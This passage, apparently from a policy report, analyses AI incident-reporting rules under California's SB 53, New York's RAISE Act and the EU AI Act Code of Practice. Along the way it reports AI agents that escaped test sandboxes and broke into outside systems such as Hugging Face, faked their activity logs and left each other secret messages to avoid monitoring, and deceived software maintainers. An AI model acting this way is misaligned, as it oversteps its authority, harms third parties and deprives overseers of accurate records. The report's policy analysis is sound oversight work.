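| **Anthropic** (three cases) | From April 2026 | July 30 | Irregular, the three victims and the software library | Anthropic |
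| **Anthropic** (fourth case) | January 2026 | September 9 | The affected parties | Anthropic |
| **UK AISI** | July 25 to 28, 2026 | August 4 | GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties | UK AISI |
| **Meta** | Unclear | August 5 | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Google** (three cases) | By July 2026 | September | Unclear | Unclear |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected a break-in by itself. Many of the other cases would probably have stayed secret if the testers had not checked their own records and decided to publish what they found.

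### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law requires incident reports from anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. Some of the law's other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

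Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- somebody steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

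A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading human control.

These definitions leave large gaps. If thieves copied the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt. Developers can't recall stolen weights, so officials would need the warning as early as possible.

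The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force in December 2026** | Yes | No |
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York |
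| **Normal deadline** | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| **Who receives reports** | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
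| **Public information** | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymous yearly totals from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A report to either state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so the public can't read what developers have sent. Members of the public can also send reports through a portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes.

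Neither law requires a developer whose model breaks into an organisation's systems to tell that organisation. Anthropic did so voluntarily. A company that reported a break-in only to the state would meet its duty under these laws, even if the victim kept using passwords stolen in the break-in.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible colleagues about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who reported. The law has no similar protection for going to a journalist, and a late amendment removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An engineer at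 an outside testing firm who sees a break-in may therefore lack this protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists whistleblower protection as a feature of SB 53 that the RAISE Act lacks. The RAISE Act, New York's law, instead requires large developers to register with the new office and pay its running costs.

The penalties are small for large developers. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which the legislature reduced from $10 million. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, about the minimum to count as large. Only large developers can be fined, so a new company with little revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and face no penalty under either state's law.

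### The federal attempt to override state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order, in which Trump objects to 50 different sets of state rules.

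An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California officials were still applying SB 53 in August 2026, eight months after the president signed his order. Congress could override SB 53 with a federal law, or a court could strike it down. In about September, Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and the Senate's talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by the end of that month.

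Either state can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is about as strict or stricter. A company would then have to follow only one set of rules, though New York would still want copies of its reports. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have these legal duties to report incidents. The White House accord includes no such duty.

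### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and SB 53 applies to its unreleased models as well as those on sale. No weights were stolen in the break-in, and nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third categories. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, which rules out the second. Only the deception category could apply, and only if the incident meets all of its conditions.

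Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed these conditions for the Institute for Law and AI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

A model must first have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this had happened, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence became stronger in August. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Companies rely on such logs to see what their agents have done, so faking them looks very much like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring.

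The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside the sandbox and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to find out whether the agents would deceive the company or attack a real business. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the words of the law better.

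Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries. But hundreds of agents escaped together and attacked a company, which arguably shows how a much more damaging attack might begin. The law does not define how much additional risk is "material", and the developer has to make the first judgement.

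If the incident met all the conditions, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI knew by July 21 that its agents were responsible, and counting from that date, the report would have been due by August 5. The deadline could have been later if OpenAI discovered the deception only after July 21. Under New York's rule, which was not yet in force, the company would have had until July 24, also counting from July 21.

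California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state lawmakers at an August 10 hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood did not publish their findings until later that month. A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the law's limits, saying that lawmakers had not intended it to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

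The other cases fit the definition even less well. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and misreading the evidence or acting recklessly isn't deception under the law. In UK AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 did deceive strangers who maintained a software project, but SB 53 counts only deception against the model's developer. If a model invented a dozen people to trick a member of the public, its developer would have to report it only if the trick led to injury or a catastrophe.

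In this case, a report would have given Cal OES little information beyond what was in OpenAI's public statement. A wider law could have achieved more in Google's cases. If it had required companies to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system, a government could have known about those cases in July instead of learning about them from the press in September.

### Investigations and penalties so far

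No critical safety incident report under SB 53 is publicly known, but the reports are confidential, so companies may have filed some. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Cal OES must produce yearly reports starting in January 2027. These may show whether it has reviewed any incidents, but they won't name the companies.

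The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI break-in. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, it could have violated another part of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. These frameworks must cover the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. A company that promised in its framework to monitor such tests closely could break the law by failing to do so.

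In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. No fine for this or any other alleged violation of SB 53 appears to be public.

Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for important records but got little, according to Mission Local. They can ask a company questions and question its executives in public. An attorney general who brings a case can also get documents through the courts, but needs some reason to suspect a violation, and a narrower reporting duty leaves fewer violations to investigate.

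### Models that never leave the company

Both state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. But a model doesn't count as released if only the company's staff use it, or if outsiders receive it mainly for testing. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing anything about it. For example, neither law would require a transparency report on GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI never released it.

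The states do require developers to give them some information about such models confidentially. Large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. They can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the new office has to agree to it. An earlier version of California's bill would have made these assessments public, but late amendments made them confidential.

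These summaries depend on what the company decides to assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty without minimum requirements for the assessment encourages companies to do less rigorous assessments, or none. In a hypothetical example, company A spends six weeks testing whether an internal model could disable its monitoring, and finds that it sometimes can. Company B has a similar model but only asks its engineers whether they have seen any problems. A's summary will look worse, even though A assessed its model more carefully.

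California officials may also find it hard to share the summaries. SB 53 expressly lets them send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention summaries of internal risks. This could matter a great deal if a company reported an unexpected hacking ability in a summary, since a federal agency would be much better able than Cal OES to judge the danger. The RAISE Act allows the New York office to share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies.

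Arnold and Llerena expect internal models to become a larger problem. Developers usually use more capable models internally than they sell, and may run them with fewer safeguards. If those models speed up the company's own research, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know could widen. One of the models responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased at the time.

### Should companies have to report more?

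Arnold and Llerena argue that current laws require reports too late. A developer does not have to report an incident until it determines that the incident involved deception and increased the risk of a catastrophe. But officials often need a report, and the chance to ask questions, before anyone can tell whether either is true.

They propose that companies report incidents that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or show that safety measures failed. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. They also want officials to be able to update the list of reportable incidents through regulations as they learn more. When journalists asked about the break-ins, Governor Gavin Newsom's office said that SB 53 was designed to be updated. But the law's required yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the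 definition of an incident, which the legislature would have to widen itself.

A short report also can't answer the most important questions about an incident. Arnold and Llerena list many that were still unanswered in July, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier warnings. They want agencies to have investigative powers so that a company can't decline to answer.

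Later events support this proposal, because OpenAI and Anthropic each decided how much outside investigators could see. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, but their report covered only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although the company had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded, so they could describe what the agents did much better than what the company should have done. Anthropic later gave METR broader access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks.

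Voluntary disclosure still has some advantages. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Within a week of finding its first three cases, Anthropic published a far more detailed account of them than either state law would have required. It then encouraged other companies to do the same. If every disclosure could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers might insist on publishing a shorter account, and publishing it later.

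However, Arnold and Llerena point out that the companies that volunteer the most information also attract the most criticism. Google avoided two months of bad publicity by saying nothing. OpenAI's record is mixed, since it had not disclosed a May incident at a German website that Reuters connected to the company. A reporting duty that applied to every company would reduce the advantage of staying quiet.

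The main objection to stricter rules is their cost, especially for small companies. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, warned that such rules could create a regulatory "moat" that protects OpenAI from newer competitors, but he also thought the protections might be necessary.

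Kimura's objection applies much more to monitoring than to reporting. Continuous monitoring requires staff and computing power, whereas writing a few paragraphs about a break-in takes almost no extra work once a company has investigated it. Answering an agency's questions in detail takes more work than that, but less than monitoring. To limit the work, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report most incidents periodically. For urgent ones, a company could send a brief notice first and the full report after it has dealt with the problem. Reporting in two steps would also have suited Anthropic, whose explanation of its first three cases changed within six weeks.

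Too many reports could overwhelm the officials who have to read them. In Anthropic's larger search, the first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, but a closer review found only the four incidents the company already knew about. A law that made companies report every sign of internet access would make the serious cases hard to find.

But a law could be much broader than SB 53 without coming near that number. If it covered every case in which a company's model entered an outsider's system without permission, the known incidents of 2026 would have produced about ten reports: four from Anthropic, three from Google, two from OpenAI and one from Meta. Cal OES could read ten reports in a day. There may have been many more incidents that nobody disclosed, but that would be a reason to require reports.

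Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a report on a successful break-in could help other attackers or the company's rivals. Arnold and Llerena favour clear confidentiality rules and sometimes letting companies combine or anonymise their reports. They also want governments to tell the public about incidents where possible, and note that much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face break-in came from outside experts who discussed it openly. Those experts could not have had that discussion if they had seen only California's anonymous yearly totals. A state could instead publish a short account of each serious incident, without the method of attack, after the victim has repaired its systems.

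If companies must report an incident only after they discover it, they also have a reason not to look very hard. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, and if it had been reportable in California, the 15 days would have started only then. A company that never searched its records would never have had to report it. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring would help, despite its cost, because companies would find break-ins sooner and would find it harder to claim ignorance.

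## Writing the rules together: the EU Code of Practice

California wrote its definition of a reportable incident into SB 53, so only the legislature can widen it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives developers broad duties, and a separate Code of Practice explains in detail how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers.

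### What developers and deployers owe under the AI Act

The Act calls developers "providers" and deployers "downstream providers". It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines define these as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ computing operations to train, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains.

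Every developer of such a model must document it for regulators and deployers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Publishing the weights exempts a developer from some ordinary duties but not from those on systemic risk. The American framework of 2026 leaves out open-weight models for now.

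Suppose a company uses another company's model to build a program that sorts job applications. The company building the program doesn't know how the developer trained the model, so the developer has to tell it enough about the model's abilities and limits. That company is then responsible for the finished program. This division of responsibility fits what each party knows, since the developer will never see the applicants. The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, with its own rules on accuracy and human oversight.

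For now, only the developer's part is in force. An amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery, but not the duties for general-purpose models. The amendment has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Until the high-risk rules apply, applicants whom the hiring program treats unfairly have to rely on older laws, such as those against discrimination.

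Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared, and kept them short. For example, the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify how many tests to run or who should run them. Formal technical standards take years to write, and testing methods change much faster. Lawmakers therefore directed the AI Office to arrange a code, and allowed the Commission to set the rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. A developer that stayed out of the drafting risked having to follow rules it had no part in writing.

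### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

Drafting began in September 2024 with four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing it within companies. Nine of the thirteen experts wrote the safety and security chapter. Its chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). One of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, had joined Kolt in proposing confidential reporting the year before.

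The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and after each one they collected comments in writing and at meetings, then revised the text. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the Commission had expected the final version in May 2025. It came out on July 10, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

The Code became shorter during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all developers and 16 more for those whose models pose systemic risks. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, partly because some were merged. But the third draft also dropped the key performance indicators, which were meant to measure whether a company was keeping its commitments and would have made the Code easier to enforce.

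Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops during each round. The Commission had announced these workshops before the drafting began, explaining that the Code was mainly addressed to developers. It promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

### From the risk framework to the model report

A developer that follows the safety chapter starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, much like the documents that companies published after the Seoul summit. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. For each of the four, it defines measurable levels of ability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the protections it would need at each level. It also estimates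 when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far.

The developer must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office the full text within five business days of finalizing it. The developer then tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for errors in the tests. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not go ahead and might have to withdraw a model that is already on the market.

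That is much firmer than a promise that a company "may consider" a pause, but the developer still defines what is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because words such as "severe" have no measurable meaning. The Code will improve on this only if the AI Office rejects vague definitions.

The chapter also recommends ways to assign responsibility inside the company. In one, a senior executive who does not run research or products monitors how the company handles risk. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, so many companies would have to change how they work or justify another arrangement.

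The developer then submits a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let officials check whether a summary such as "the model failed most attempts" leaves out near successes. The developer also has to describe how it reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

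The AI Office gets much more information than CAISI does under a voluntary testing agreement, but possibly too late to influence the launch. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. For a model launched on November 17, 2026, as GPT-6.2 Astra was, the full report could arrive as late as December 8. The Code doesn't set aside time for officials to review a model before its release or require them to approve the release.

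Developers can also black out parts of the report if national security law requires it. An American company might therefore have to withhold from the AI Office what US agencies found in a classified test of its model's hacking ability.

The Code also has a gap for models that are never released. A model report is due only when a model goes on the market, so the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would not need one. The report has to describe how the company has used the model internally, including to develop other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that the Code does not specify what this description should contain. They suggest that companies disclose how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

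The public sees only summaries of developers' frameworks and model reports, which developers publish "as necessary". The full versions go to the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

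| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Unlike California's law, the Code covers the theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt.

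Under this timetable, OpenAI had five days to report the Hugging Face break-in. It knew by July 21 that its models were responsible, so a first report was due by July 26. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but the date is not public. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the office after the post appeared.

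OpenAI reported less about its other incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September 2026, found that it had filed no formal report about the German website that its agents had used as a message board, or about RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent researchers said the agents had targeted RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempts to exploit the flaw.

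Whether OpenAI had to report these cases depends on how serious they were, and neither the Act nor the Code sets an exact threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, damage to infrastructure and similar harms, but not cybersecurity breaches, so a company could argue that the Code's five-day category goes further than the law.

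### How the rule on outside evaluation changed

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but leaves open who does it. One of its explanatory passages mentions "internal or independent external testing", which suggests a company's own staff might be enough. Civil society groups and independent testers wanted more than in-house testing, but many developers did not. The table shows the provision in three of the Code's four versions.

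| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators |
| March 2025 | Obtain an outside assessment before putting the model on the market, unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe |
| July 2025 | Have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed, or no qualified evaluator can be found |

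The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* described the first version of the testing requirement as a new feature of the draft. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, still objected to the burden of outside assessments after the third draft. The chairs kept the requirement anyway, so supporters of outside testing prevailed on the principle.

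The final version of the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises, exempts developers from external testing if they can't find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as such an effort. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone build biological weapons, so a company might find none available. It would have to justify the exception in its model report, which gives the AI Office a chance to object, though perhaps only after the launch.

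The final text also calls for evaluators to get "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The Code's wording leaves it unclear whether SecureBio's two and a half weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra would count as appropriate.

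Independent researchers gained more from the rules for testing after release. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not train its models on the researchers' tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against researchers who act responsibly. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These rules address some of the complaints about the release of GPT-2, when OpenAI chose who could study the model. Developers still choose the researchers under the Code, but they must publish their criteria.

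The chairs did not say which comment led to each change, so we cannot be sure from the wording alone who persuaded them. The wording looks like a compromise that gave one side the rule and the other much of the discretion in applying it.

### The charge of privileged access

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over the rules meant to restrain it that they serve the industry more than the public. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control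 of information.

The study concerns American policy, and its interviews show what experts believe rather than how much a company's lobbying changed a rule. But it helps explain why a meeting can matter even if nobody makes an improper request. If developers are the only people at the meeting who know how a test works, officials may come to see the problem as developers do.

In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, accused the Commission of giving developers a structural advantage. Developers had their own workshops, where they could discuss the text with the chairs. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they could submit written questions and vote on one another's. The groups argued that this access to the chairs had helped companies weaken the Code.

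The treatment of fundamental rights is some of the best evidence for their charge. The third draft made it optional to assess several risks to rights and society, and Benifei and other members of the European Parliament protested that this narrowed a law they had passed. The protest seems to have partly worked. The final version requires developers to consider these risks when they draw up their list of risks, but the only ones always on it are the four connected with weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. The dropped performance indicators also support the charge, since vague commitments suit companies better than measurable ones.

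The Commission defended consulting developers separately on the grounds that they had to follow the Code, so the chairs needed to know what was feasible. This is a reasonable argument for consulting developers, because only they can say how long a test takes or whether a safeguard would ruin a product. But it is a weaker argument for doing so separately, because a biosecurity researcher in the same workshop could have said which objections were exaggerated.

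In their closing statement, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. One constraint was that the Code could only explain duties already in the Act. The chairs also asked the Commission for measures that companies had little reason to want, including a whistleblower channel and a much larger AI Office.

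Several companies thought the chairs had been too strict. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. xAI accepted only the safety chapter and called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Earlier in July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI, had asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years.

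Meta gave up real advantages by not signing the Code, which suggests that its objections were sincere. Complaints alone would not prove that the Code is strict, since a company has reason to complain about any rule in the hope of a milder one. Companies probably won useful concessions, especially on how much they decide for themselves, without controlling the result. They could only comment on the Code, whereas they had helped write the Partnership on AI's guidance.

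### What a signature changes

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had not signed, nor had leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A developer can refuse to sign, but the Act still applies to its models. Signatories can point to the Code when the AI Office asks how they comply, while Meta has to show that its own methods are adequate, as does xAI for transparency and copyright. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Act requires it to consider their commitments when setting fines. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

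Signing the Code does not protect a company from penalties. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office cannot fine a company for breaking the Code, but it can fine one for breaking the duty in the Act that the Code explains. Signing adds little burden for a developer that already intends to follow the law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

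The duties began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could not enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, titled *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

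These fines could change a large company's decision. In the invented payoff table from the first section, a company gained $200 million by skipping safety tests. If its turnover were $20 billion, it would risk a fine of up to $600 million, so skipping the tests would no longer be worthwhile if the chance of a full fine were above one in three. California's maximum fine of $1 million could not deter the company even if it were certain to be fined.

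Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the extra questions covered protection against theft, how much access outside evaluators receive, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can get a second one and then a fine. The answers about outside evaluators may help the AI Office decide what "appropriate" access means.

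In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could go further and "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No American testing body has this power, although the Commerce Department achieved much the same with export controls on Fable 5. A recall would not work for models whose weights have been published.

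Virkkunen confirmed in October that the requests were part of enforcing the Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's break-ins after the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. These may be the August requests, since Virkkunen described nearly the same subjects in August and October.

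Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, as Constantin (2026) noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act mainly regulates models on the European market, but the break-ins happened during tests inside the companies, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not yet gone on sale. If the companies' lawyers are right that the Act does not cover the incidents, the AI Office could have strong powers over a finished model but weak ones over the tests that show whether it is safe.

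No fine or order against a developer was publicly known by early December. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that will survive in court, so this is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will be. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety practices, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Before August, SaferAI and others had urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

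The AI Office now has ways to learn of problems that companies don't report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint form for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for deployers who think a model's developer has broken the rules. Deployers had no comparable official channel in the American cases. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office.

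In July 2026 the AI safety team at the EU's AI Office had 38 staff, while the Code's chairs had backed a proposal for 100. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees across the whole office, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The office also faces political pressure from the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

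## How the public has taken part

To take part in the consultation on the EU Code, people had to comment on a long legal text that few outside companies, universities and campaign groups have time to study. Two developers have tried asking ordinary people simpler questions and using the answers to help set their models' rules. Outsiders find and report faults in models. The public can also hold companies and governments to account, mostly through campaign groups, courts and elected officials.

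These roles come with very different amounts of power. A company is free to ignore a survey, but not a court order.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which its staff write a list of principles called a "constitution". A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and training rewards answers like those it picked. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public write the principles for an experimental model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

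A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not track race, so the researchers could not balance the sample by race. They also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Only about 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large minority. Language models can still affect people who have never heard of them, for example when an employer or a hospital uses one to make decisions about them.

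Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and each person had to vote on 30 before adding one. The group contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because this kind of training can't give a model a way to contact the police, so participants could influence only what the training method could change.

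To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the measure multiplies the estimated shares of the two groups that agree:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)
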